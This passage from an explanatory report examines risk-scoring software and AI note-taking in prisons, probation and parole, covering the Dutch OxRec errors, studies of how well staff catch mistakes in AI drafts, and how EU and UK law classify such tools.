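The department could settle this by publishing a validation study. *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) is a public example. Recidiviz should be able to supply the analysis. On its product page, *Dynamic Classification*, it offers to test whether an agency's scores "actually predict violence" and to suggest improvements. According to the same page, the tool applies the agency's own classification manual, so in some states it may do little more than work through existing rules faster.

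Michigan also wants to review security levels continuously, using up-to-date data, instead of at scheduled times. A man who settled down could then move to a lower level sooner, but a false entry could also affect him sooner. The man wrongly linked to his cellmate's blade, for example, might have gone up a level before anyone asked him about the blade.

The test will be hard to interpret, because a prisoner's security level changes the behaviour the score is meant to predict. A violent man under close supervision at Level V has few chances to assault anyone, so his record may make him look safe. The department could calculate the old and new scores for the same prisoners and compare both with the violence that follows, separately for each level. It should do this before staff act on the new scores.

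### Supervision and recall

After release, probation decides how closely to supervise someone. In England and Wales, software sorts people into tiers using their scores, the officer's rating of their risk of serious harm and other facts on file. An officer can't edit a reoffending score that she thinks is too low, but she can rate the person's risk of harm higher and explain why, which may move him up a tier.

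Recall depends less on scores. An officer who believes a man has broken his licence discusses with a manager whether they can still manage his risk in the community. If they decide they can't, she writes a report on the breach and his recent behaviour, and a central team decides on behalf of the justice secretary whether to recall him. He can challenge the decision afterwards, but by then he is in prison, so it matters a great deal whether the file mentions that he phoned to explain a missed appointment.

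The Independent Sentencing Review, which the former justice secretary David Gauke led in 2025, proposes using AI for more of this work, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe. AI tools would examine someone's behaviour and history of compliance to assess whether a community sentence would suit them. During supervision, the tools would look for warning signs so that officers could intervene or change the level of supervision. The review suggests that facial recognition could also track people's movements in public places. An AI assistant would offer basic support to low-risk people, write rehabilitation plans and predict who was about to break their conditions.

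The Independent Sentencing Review's *Final report and proposals for reform* also discusses sensors for Approved Premises, the supervised hostels where some people live after prison. Staff at one hostel told the review that they had to do welfare checks at 1am and 3am, which often upset residents. Sensors that alerted staff to an injury might let residents sleep. This is a much more modest use of AI than predicting breaches.

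A basic problem with predicting breaches is that officers record more of them when they supervise someone more closely. Suppose two men each miss one appointment in ten. One reports weekly and misses about five a year, while the other reports monthly and misses about one. If the software counts missed appointments, the first man looks five times worse. An officer might then see him even more often, which would give him more appointments to miss. Using the share of appointments missed would correct this error, but it wouldn't help with breaches that officers discover only because they are watching someone closely.

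*Towards AI?* (Nellis, 2026), a critical paper by an emeritus professor of criminal justice, places the AI proposals within a larger plan for tougher electronic monitoring, which press releases called "prison outside prison". In this account, the tools would save officers time, but they would also make it practical to control many more people in the community and produce more reasons to send them back to prison. The review itself says the government should publish evaluations of any technology it pilots, and warns that sentencing and recall could suffer if judges and staff don't trust it.

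### Wrong scores in Dutch probation

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, a tool that estimates the chance of reoffending within two years. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. The justice inspectorate found that the tool had never calculated the risk correctly.

The largest error was that the software had swapped OxRec's formulas for people who have been in prison and people who haven't. This made scores too low for people who had been in prison and too high for everyone else. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, but that error alone would change a predicted risk of 40% by only one or two percentage points.

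Other problems came from using the tool on people unlike those it was built for. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch officers also used it for people who had never been to prison or hadn't yet been convicted. Eleven of its 13 questions were defined differently in the Netherlands. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. Officers couldn't enter a severe mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as having none and scored people with psychosis too low.

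Before the launch, a test on Dutch data showed that the tool predicted less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75. The scores were also too high, so the developer lowered everyone's in the same way. This could correct the average predicted risk, but it couldn't make the tool better at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid estimated how often all these faults together put people in the wrong risk category:

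| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The estimates come from simulations of the possible combinations of answers, not from rescoring real files, so the true shares could differ. A "right" category is the one the tool's developer intended, whether or not the person went on to behave as predicted.

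Officers could disagree with the score but had to give reasons. The software showed them the result immediately before they entered their own conclusion. Some told inspectors that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own judgement, and that it could decide the matter when they were unsure. In a training podcast, they heard that their judgement without it was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their conclusions matched the score in 78% of cases.

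OxRec's designers also included income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, which the inspectorate says may indirectly discriminate against people with a migration background. Probation had deliberately removed migration background itself from the questions. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told FedScoop that AI is good at finding such stand-ins even when developers tell it not to use a characteristic.

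Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) announced that the probation service would stop using OxRec from 12 February 2026. Officers now make a structured assessment without it, and a colleague may check their work. The ministry believes a sound score makes advice more consistent, so it wants to bring the tool back once the probation service has corrected it.

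The ministry says nobody can work out whether the wrong scores changed the advice in individual cases, because a person made the final judgement and that judgement can't be reconstructed. This is probably true of any one case, and it is an uncomfortable result of having a person decide. But researchers could recalculate the old scores across all the cases and check whether officers disagreed with the tool more often when it was wrong. If officers didn't, their judgement did little to protect people from the tool's errors.

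### Deciding on release

When the Parole Board for England and Wales considers a prisoner, his dossier normally includes his OASys assessment and scores. The panel must decide whether detaining him is still necessary to protect the public. It can release a prisoner with a high score or refuse one with a low score, as long as it explains its decision. The prisoner can ask the Board to reconsider on limited grounds.

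American federal prisons give risk scores more power. A 2018 law, the First Step Act, lets prisoners earn time credits for taking courses and working. A tool called PATTERN estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending from facts such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison, and places them in one of four categories. Those with minimum or low risk can use their credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervision. Those with medium or high risk can still earn credits, but normally need the warden's approval to use them.

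The Justice Department's 2025 list describes PATTERN as "agentic" AI, which usually means software that carries out tasks by itself. This is odd because published versions of PATTERN only add up points. Hoffman-Andrews worries that the tool is "essentially deciding who has access to certain programming and services". The warden can make exceptions, but the prisoner has to persuade the warden to overrule the score.

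Louisiana went further in 2024 by limiting parole to prisoners with a low score on a tool called TIGER. ProPublica reported in 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, whom the tool rated a moderate risk. He could no longer apply for parole, despite his good record in prison. The tool relied mostly on facts about his past that he couldn't change. A parole board still makes every decision to release someone in Louisiana, but it can't consider prisoners like Alexander, so it can't override their scores.

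Cartwright cautions that Louisiana's system differs from the one Michigan is testing, which concerns security levels, not parole. But Michigan also needs to say what happens after the software gives its result. If staff must write a long justification to change a level but can accept it with one click, most will probably accept it.

### Human judgement compared with formulas

The Dutch podcast exaggerated a real finding. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared human predictions with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. People clearly did better in only a small minority of studies, and experience didn't reduce the formulas' advantage. People did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview.

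That last result complicates the case for having software do the paperwork so that officers can concentrate on talking to people. Interviews can still serve purposes other than prediction, such as understanding someone's needs or persuading him to accept treatment. But a good conversation can make a dangerous man seem safe, much as Mr B's cheerful behaviour misled the nurse at reception.

Complicated software isn't always much better than people at predicting reoffending. In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked who would reoffend within two years. The volunteers were right roughly two times in three, about as often as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did just as well.

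Two years later, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes. Dressel and Farid had told volunteers after each case whether they were right, which helped them learn. Probation officers seldom find out so quickly, if at all. Statistical tools tended to do better than Lin's volunteers when the volunteers didn't get this feedback or had more information about each person. So officers probably predict better than chance, but a sound formula will usually be more accurate.

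Seeing a risk score can improve people's predictions without making them as accurate as the score. In experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, online participants predicted defendants' behaviour better when they saw a risk score, but they would have done better still by copying it. They also couldn't judge the score's accuracy or their own.

Studies of working professionals are more relevant, and most reflect poorly on their judgment. A 2012 Ontario study by Stephen Wormith and colleagues found that staff who overrode a risk tool mostly raised people's risk levels, especially for sexual offenders, and that the overrides made the predictions less accurate. In a 2023 study of American bail judges, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations. The other 10% did better, apparently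 because they made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details.

A more accurate score doesn't automatically produce better decisions either. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain crimes. The judges responded to the scores, but the researchers found no clear fall in imprisonment or reoffending. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because of their age. This leniency made the judges' decisions less consistent with the predictions, but many people would think it was right.

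These studies support a narrow use of overrides. An officer should change a score when she knows something important that the formula leaves out, such as a stroke that has left a man unable to walk. She should be more cautious about changing it because of a bad feeling about someone, or because of a shocking offence that the formula has already counted. She should always be able to reject a score that makes no sense, since the Dutch case shows that software can apply the wrong formula for years.

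If Dutch officers disagreed with the score in 22% of 43,500 cases, they did so more than 9,500 times a year. Probation agencies could record the reasons for these overrides and later check who reoffended. They could then tell officers which reasons had improved their predictions, which is feedback officers now lack.

### Calculating a release date

For most prisoners on fixed terms, the date of release is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a man receives a 900-day sentence with release after one third, and has already spent 60 days in prison on remand:

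days left = 900 × 1/3 − 60 = 240

If the clerk misses the remand credit, the man stays in prison for 300 more days and is wrongfully detained for the last 60. A mistake about the law can have a larger effect. If his offence requires him to serve half his sentence, he should spend another 390 days in prison, so calculating his release at one third of the sentence would free him 150 days too early.

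The calculation also affects his supervision. Under the new English scheme that The National describes, people released after a third of their sentence spend the next third under intensive supervision. They wear an electronic tag until three-fifths of the way through the sentence. For this man, the tag would come off at day 540 and active supervision would end at day 600. An error in the sentence length would move all these dates.

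Real cases are often harder. A man may have several sentences, some running at the same time and others one after another, for offences covered by different release rules. He may also have time to serve from an earlier recall. Staff have to find all the court documents, interpret them correctly and check no other warrant requires them to keep him.

Prisons in England and Wales released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. The problem became a political crisis in October 2025, when staff at Chelmsford prison freed Hadush Kebatu, a convicted sex offender whom they should have handed over to immigration officials. Police found him two days later. The mistake had little to do with calculating his release date, so a better calculator would probably not have prevented it.

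The following month the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, told Parliament that staff at Wandsworth prison could start using AI to reduce such mistakes. The ministry's ideas included reading court paperwork, combining records from different systems, checking whether a prisoner had used other names, and helping with sentence calculations. Reading warrants and matching names are reasonable jobs for AI, because warrants vary in wording and names vary in spelling. A member of staff can compare each result with the original.

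An ordinary program should calculate the release date. Unlike a language model, it will give the same answer every time, and lawyers can check its rules line by line. But if AI misreads 60 days of remand as 50, the program will calculate the wrong date. Prisons could also ask prisoners to check the figures, since they have a strong reason to notice missing credit and probably know how long they spent on remand. They have less reason to report a mistake that frees them early, so staff would need to check for those mistakes themselves.

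Ordinary programs can also get release dates wrong. From 2002, Washington State's prison software gave some prisoners too much credit for good behaviour because programmers had misapplied a court ruling. A crime victim's family noticed a wrong release date and alerted the corrections department in December 2012, but officials repeatedly postponed the repair and kept using the faulty dates. When the governor announced the error in December 2015, the state estimated that it had released as many as 3,200 people early, usually by several weeks. At least two of them had killed someone when they should still have been in prison.

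A clerk who misunderstands a rule may get dozens of release dates wrong, but the same mistake in software affects every prisoner the rule covers. The software's mistake is also easier to find, because an auditor can calculate the release dates for a few dozen varied sentences by hand and compare them with the software's. Prisons should do this whenever the law or the software changes, and stop relying on the software's dates as soon as they find a difference they can't explain.

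## What staff catch when they check AI output

Staff can check a release date by redoing the arithmetic, but to check a draft case note, the officer who approves it has to compare it with the conversation it came from. The best evidence on this kind of checking comes from medicine, where researchers have tested how many mistakes doctors find in AI-drafted notes and summaries.

### What a proper check requires

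The officer needs something to compare the draft with, such as the recording, the transcript or a fresh memory of the meeting. Without it, she can only judge whether the note sounds right, and a language model's mistakes usually sound right. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial note-taking tools included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call would know that no examination took place, but a colleague who read the note a month later might well believe that one had.

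Checking also takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. That is nearly half of the ten minutes the Ministry of Justice assumes each summary saves, though the ten minutes may already allow for some checking. Other drafts may take more time to edit than they save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and clinics that found AI-drafted replies often missed the clinical context.

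The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that saving a few minutes across many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time. Managers who want staff to check AI output carefully will therefore have to schedule time for it.

An inexperienced officer may miss errors in an AI draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked from that draft, and only the least experienced left the false statement in. One doctor missing one error is weak evidence, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time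 when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time, so experience helped, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The person checking also has to know how others will use the text. Calder and colleagues point out that a detail added to a witness statement could make a weak case look strong enough to charge. A new constable might leave in a detail that a prosecutor would rely on.

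Finally, an officer must be free to reject the draft without suffering for it. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect staff to feel most constrained by AI in high-risk cases, where an officer who departs from its output risks her reputation if things go wrong. They mainly discuss risk scores, but managers could create similar pressure over notes by praising staff for approving drafts quickly. Staff also need to know whose job it is to check the draft. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute varied widely in how they saw responsibility for oversight.

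### Wrong statements and missing ones

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the original documents and mark anything important that was missing. The clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half with software that flagged likely errors. Without the software, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. An AI model labeled which omissions counted, although its labels matched those of two clinicians nearly as well as the two clinicians' labels matched each other.

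These reviewers had the source and knew to look for omissions. A probation officer who did equally well would still miss half of them, and the 11.4 minutes she spent checking would exceed the assumed time saving.

Other tests have given higher and lower figures. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In another study they cite, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to spot than missing facts because the sentence around them often stops making sense.

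The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, although *For the record* takes the view that omissions are harder to find. A false statement is visible, but a reader skimming a fluent page can still miss it.

People can do much better than this. *For the record* also cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are probably easier to catch than false details in a language model's output, because they often leave a word that looks odd in its sentence.

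Handwritten notes have gaps too. In the emergency department test, the 50 drafts contained six omissions, while 21 of the 36 notes that doctors wrote by hand for the same cases left out the same items. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The consultations were simulated and the comparison was strict, but an officer's own note would probably fail such a test too.

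The amount of editing staff do is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use AI notes, and 41% said they correct nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The second group may have better drafts, or may read them less carefully. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct details such as names, doses and tests, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move text between headings. A heavily edited note could therefore still leave out the most important thing the patient said.

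Probation officers may do better than the clinicians in these tests because they attended the meeting being written up. They may also do worse, because nobody is watching them and they may have many other notes to approve. Errors in their notes are also harder to define than a wrong drug dose, since two experienced officers could disagree about whether a man "minimised" his offence. The medical percentages therefore give only a rough idea of what probation staff would catch, but they suggest that a quick read is unlikely to catch nearly everything.

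### The pull of the first account

People tend to give too much weight to the first account they read, which psychologists call anchoring. In *First Impressions*, Claire, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 278 American adults who were choosing products for a friend. For each of four products, including a camera and a dog lead, participants read a basic description and gave a rating. They then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, rated the product again, read whichever they hadn't yet seen, and gave a final rating. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries so that they contradicted the reviews.

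The AI summary had more influence on people who read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about as much influence in either order. Negative summaries changed people's ratings more than positive ones did. Participants consistently said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. An official who says a summary didn't affect her decision may therefore not have noticed that it did.

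A summary can influence readers without telling them anything new. In the experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), the AI wrote its summaries only from the headlines and snippets that every participant could see, but the summaries changed people's attitudes.

Deciding whether to recall someone to prison is very different from choosing a dog lead, and a manager has more reason than a shopper to read carefully. But she also has less time, and she may open the summary first, as professionals often do. Before the trial in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, half of the surgeons surveyed said they read an assistant's summary before the patient's chart. The shopping experiment suggests that the original entries could still change a manager's mind after a misleading summary, if she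 opens them.

A draft may also anchor an officer who checks it days later, by altering what she remembers. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the first group and 14% of the second said they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

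A single verb in a draft, such as saying that a man "admitted" missing an appointment, could change how his officer remembers the conversation. If she checks Monday's note on Friday, she may approve it because it matches a memory that came partly from the note. Checking the draft before her next appointment would reduce this risk and take no more time than checking it later, provided her schedule has a gap.

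### Officials who receive algorithmic advice

Officials do not always show automation bias. In a 2023 study, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the largest of the three experiments, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm. They may have been unusually wary, because the Netherlands had just been through a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had helped to single out innocent families.

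In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomized whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score before deciding on pretrial release. Seeing the score made little difference to the decisions overall. People can therefore ignore an algorithm as well as follow it too readily, and ignoring it doesn't help when it is right.

The most encouraging study concerns a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

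The hotline staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had their own reasons to doubt a strange score. An officer who reads the draft just after a meeting can likewise check it against what she remembers. A manager reviewing the case six months later has only the approved note, so she can't make up for a careless check by the officer.

### How many errors would remain

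Even a good check misses many errors when a service produces a very large number of notes. The Ministry of Justice had counted about 1.2 million summaries by the end of July 2026. If one in 200 contained a serious error and officers caught 80% of those errors, about 1,200 would remain. Both rates are invented, since the ministry hasn't published real ones.

errors remaining = summaries × error rate × share missed

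errors remaining = 1,200,000 × 1/200 × 0.2 = 1,200

That is about one serious error for every 200 people on the probation caseload. If officers caught errors at the lower rates that clinicians managed in the experiments, far more would remain:

| Share of serious errors caught | Errors caught | Errors left in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 1,800 | 4,200 |

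These totals don't show that the tool has made records worse. If officers writing by hand made a serious error in one of every 500 notes, the same number of meetings would have produced 2,400 such errors. The tool would then improve on that if officers caught 80% of its errors, but not if they caught 50%.

Catching 80% may be difficult because serious errors would be rare. An officer who uses the tool for four meetings a week would see one serious error in about 50 weeks. Between serious errors she would approve about 199 other drafts, and each would give her more reason to trust the next. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a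 hundred did. Reading a note is a different task, but an officer also has to stay alert for something she rarely finds.

Services could give staff more practice by planting errors in training exercises. Airport security does something similar by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. A planted error should never go into a live case file, where someone might forget to remove it.

### Recordings and links to the source

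The most thorough check is to listen to the meeting again. But replaying a 40-minute recording takes 40 minutes, or 20 at double speed, and the tool supposedly saves only 10 minutes per meeting. An officer who replayed one meeting in four at normal speed would use up the time saved on all four.

The recording is still worth keeping for the few notes that someone disputes. If a man says he never admitted missing an appointment, his officer can find that part of the recording and settle the matter in a couple of minutes. Without it, they have only the note and his denial. When ministers began testing Justice Transcribe for court hearings, the Law Society's vice-president, Brett Dixon, called for courts to keep the audio so that people could check accuracy, New Law Journal reported. The case for keeping audio is at least as strong for probation meetings, which lack the other witnesses present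 at a court hearing.

Keeping recordings reduces the privacy of the people in them. A recording includes everything a man said about his relatives and his health, as well as the parts that belong in his file, and he may say less if he knows that the service will store it. A probation service could limit the harm by deleting recordings after a set period, but the period has to be long enough for people to use them to challenge a note. A recording deleted after a month would be no use to someone recalled to prison in the third month because of a disputed note.

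Links make it much quicker to check a draft against a recording. If every sentence in the draft links to the moment in the audio it came from, an officer who spends 15 seconds on each of 20 sentences can check them all in five minutes. The links should lead to the audio as well as the transcript, because the transcript may be wrong. The officer also has to follow the links, since a link beside a false sentence may only make the sentence look better supported.

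These links still don't expose omissions. The breast surgery team tested AI summaries with citations on 62 patients' charts in September 2025. Staff rated 85% of the summaries highly for citing their sources but scored 45% badly for omitting relevant information. To find omissions, an officer also needs links from the conversation to the note, which highlight important parts of the conversation that the note leaves out.

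### Automatic checks and sampled audits

The software that Bedi and colleagues tested highlights sentences in the source that seem important and are missing from the summary. Clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the software. When they used it, the clinician or the software found 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves found only 60.3%, and that increase could have been due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the software, so showing clinicians a missing fact doesn't ensure that they add it.

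The software can also highlight too much text to be useful. It highlighted 29% of sentences in transcripts of medical consultations. A 40-minute probation meeting might run to 6,000 words, so at that rate an officer would have to reread about 1,750 of them, which would take roughly seven minutes. In long hospital records, the software highlighted well over half of the text.

A simpler approach is to ask another AI model whether a note contains mistakes. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI evaluation company Composo, tested eight versions of this on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single error. The models usually gave the flawed note the lower score when the error was a false or altered statement, but most versions did little better than chance when it was an omission. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports the same weakness. Litvak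 planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

Fox and colleagues had software list the important facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. This worked better than asking whether anything was missing. The method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. It also named the missing fact, so a person could check the flag quickly.

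If all 6,000 serious errors in the invented probation example were omissions, the method would find about 1,500 of them and raise about 32,000 false alarms. Each of the 12,000 officers would see fewer than three flags over nearly ten months. When the researchers ran the method on notes from real products, it flagged 22.4% of those with no known errors. At that rate, each officer would get more than 20 false alarms, which is still a reasonable number to check to find missing facts. But officers who learned to rely on the flags could miss the many omissions that the software doesn't catch.

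Sampled audits can show how many errors there are, but they won't correct most of them. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 of 7,545 AI notes for omissions, fabrications, bias and things included by accident. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

Probation would need a larger sample. In the invented example, one approved note in 1,000 still contains a serious error. Auditors who checked 356 notes would find no serious errors about 70% of the time, and managers might wrongly conclude that the notes were safe. If they checked 12,000 notes, or 1% of the total, they would find about 12 errors, assuming they missed nothing. Listening to 12,000 recordings of 40 minutes each would take 8,000 hours, which is about five years' work for one person and 4% of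 the 200,000 hours that the ministry estimated the tool had saved.

Auditors should compare the recording with both the AI's draft and the note the officer approved. The errors in the draft would show how accurate the tool is, and the share corrected in the approved note would show how often the officer caught them. If auditors check only approved notes, they can't tell whether a note is accurate because the tool made few errors or because the officer corrected them.

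The results will also depend heavily on what auditors count as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 565 medical notes in which two AI models reviewed possible errors that other software had found. Changing only the models' instructions raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper also cites a study in which ten clinicians agreed only weakly on whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine. A probation service should therefore write down its definition of a serious error before the first audit and keep it unchanged, or it won't know whether the notes are getting better.

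### Writing first and correcting afterwards

An officer could avoid some anchoring by writing down what mattered in the meeting before she opens the draft. Five short points would be enough, such as "rang on Tuesday, no answer" or "worried about his brother". She would then look for each point in the draft, which takes a minute or two. Omissions are easier to find this way because she is looking for something specific, which is also why listing facts helped the software. She also keeps doing a little of the thinking she did when she wrote the whole note.

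No trial has yet shown that this works in probation, and busy officers might start copying their five points from the draft. The software could prevent that by hiding the draft until they had written something. A manager deciding on a recall could likewise read the key original entries and record a provisional view before opening the summary. The shopping experiment supports that order only indirectly.

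The person the note describes may be the best person to check it, since he knows whether he rang and whether he or his brother drinks. Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read their medical notes, and published the results in 2020. About one in five reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. These were the patients' own judgements, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to answer the survey.

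People on probation have reasons to dispute accurate statements in their officers' notes and to leave errors unchallenged. They may not want to argue with someone who can start their recall. Officers also can't show them everything, such as a warning from a former partner. But they could safely check much of the note, including dates, addresses, work, medication and their own explanations for missed appointments. The officer could read these parts aloud at the start of the next meeting, which would take perhaps two minutes and help people who struggle to read.

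If the officer and the offender disagree about a fact in the note, the recording can often settle it. If they disagree about a judgement, such as whether he takes his offence seriously, the officer should keep her own view and record his objection beside it. Colleagues who copy the note into later reports must copy the objection too. Otherwise the next reader will see only the officer's version, and software that summarises the file may leave the objection out.

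## How laws and official rules separate clerical from decisive uses

How the rules classify AI software determines whether an agency has a legal duty to check its output or disclose its use. RAND, an American research institute, notes in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) that criminal justice tools vary widely in how much they influence human judgement, but people often govern them as one category. The main laws and official rules do distinguish between tools, but they draw the lines differently.

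Two hypothetical tools illustrate the differences. One, a summariser, records a probation meeting and drafts a note for the officer to approve. The other, a flagging tool, does the same but also compares the conversation with the probationer's file and adds a banner to the note if it predicts he will reoffend.

### The EU's list of high-risk purposes

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in the instructions and sales material. An annex lists the high-risk purposes. Five of them concern law enforcement:

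- estimating someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- detecting lies
- judging how reliable evidence is
- assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending (other than solely by profiling), their personality traits or their past criminal behaviour
- profiling people during criminal investigations

The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so the list applies to prisons and probation. A separate entry covers AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case.

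The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, such as one that doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or preparing material for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives "text and speech processing" as an example of preparatory work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

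The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour.

Writing up meetings is not a listed purpose, so the summariser is probably not high-risk. If its provider sold it for preparing reoffending assessments, it might be on the list, but the provider could claim the exemption for preparatory work. The flagging tool is on the list because it predicts reoffending. It also evaluates the man's likely behaviour from his personal data, which is profiling, so it would be high-risk even if officers ignored every banner.

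Classifying tools by purpose leaves some gaps. The summariser doesn't become high-risk if it sometimes writes "he shows little remorse", although a colleague might rely on that sentence as heavily as on a banner. A suicide banner would also be hard to classify, because none of the five law enforcement purposes mentions self-harm. It might fall under the rules for medical devices, or under the list's entry on access to public services such as healthcare.

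Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. A tool that predicted crime from a man's address, debts and temperament would be illegal. A reoffending score is harder to classify, since calculating one is itself profiling. But the high-risk list includes reoffending tools that don't rely solely on profiling, so legislators evidently expected some to remain legal. The flagging tool would probably be legal because it uses the man's convictions and recorded conduct.

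The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, and clinicians who checked AI summaries without help missed about half of the omissions.

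These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for the listed purposes now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. Dutch probation could therefore bring back a corrected OxRec before the high-risk duties apply. Those duties may never apply to OxRec, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and lawyers disagree about whether a fixed formula does that.

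### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK data protection law regulates significant decisions that software makes alone, but the UK has no list of high-risk purposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules for these decisions, and the new version has applied since February 2026.

One set of rules covers organisations in general, and a separate law enforcement set covers police forces, prisons and probation when they investigate crime or carry out sentences. A probation case note normally comes under the law enforcement rules, and a prison nurse's health record under the general ones.

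Both sets of rules apply to significant decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Under the general rules, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. Under the law enforcement rules, the effect must also be adverse.

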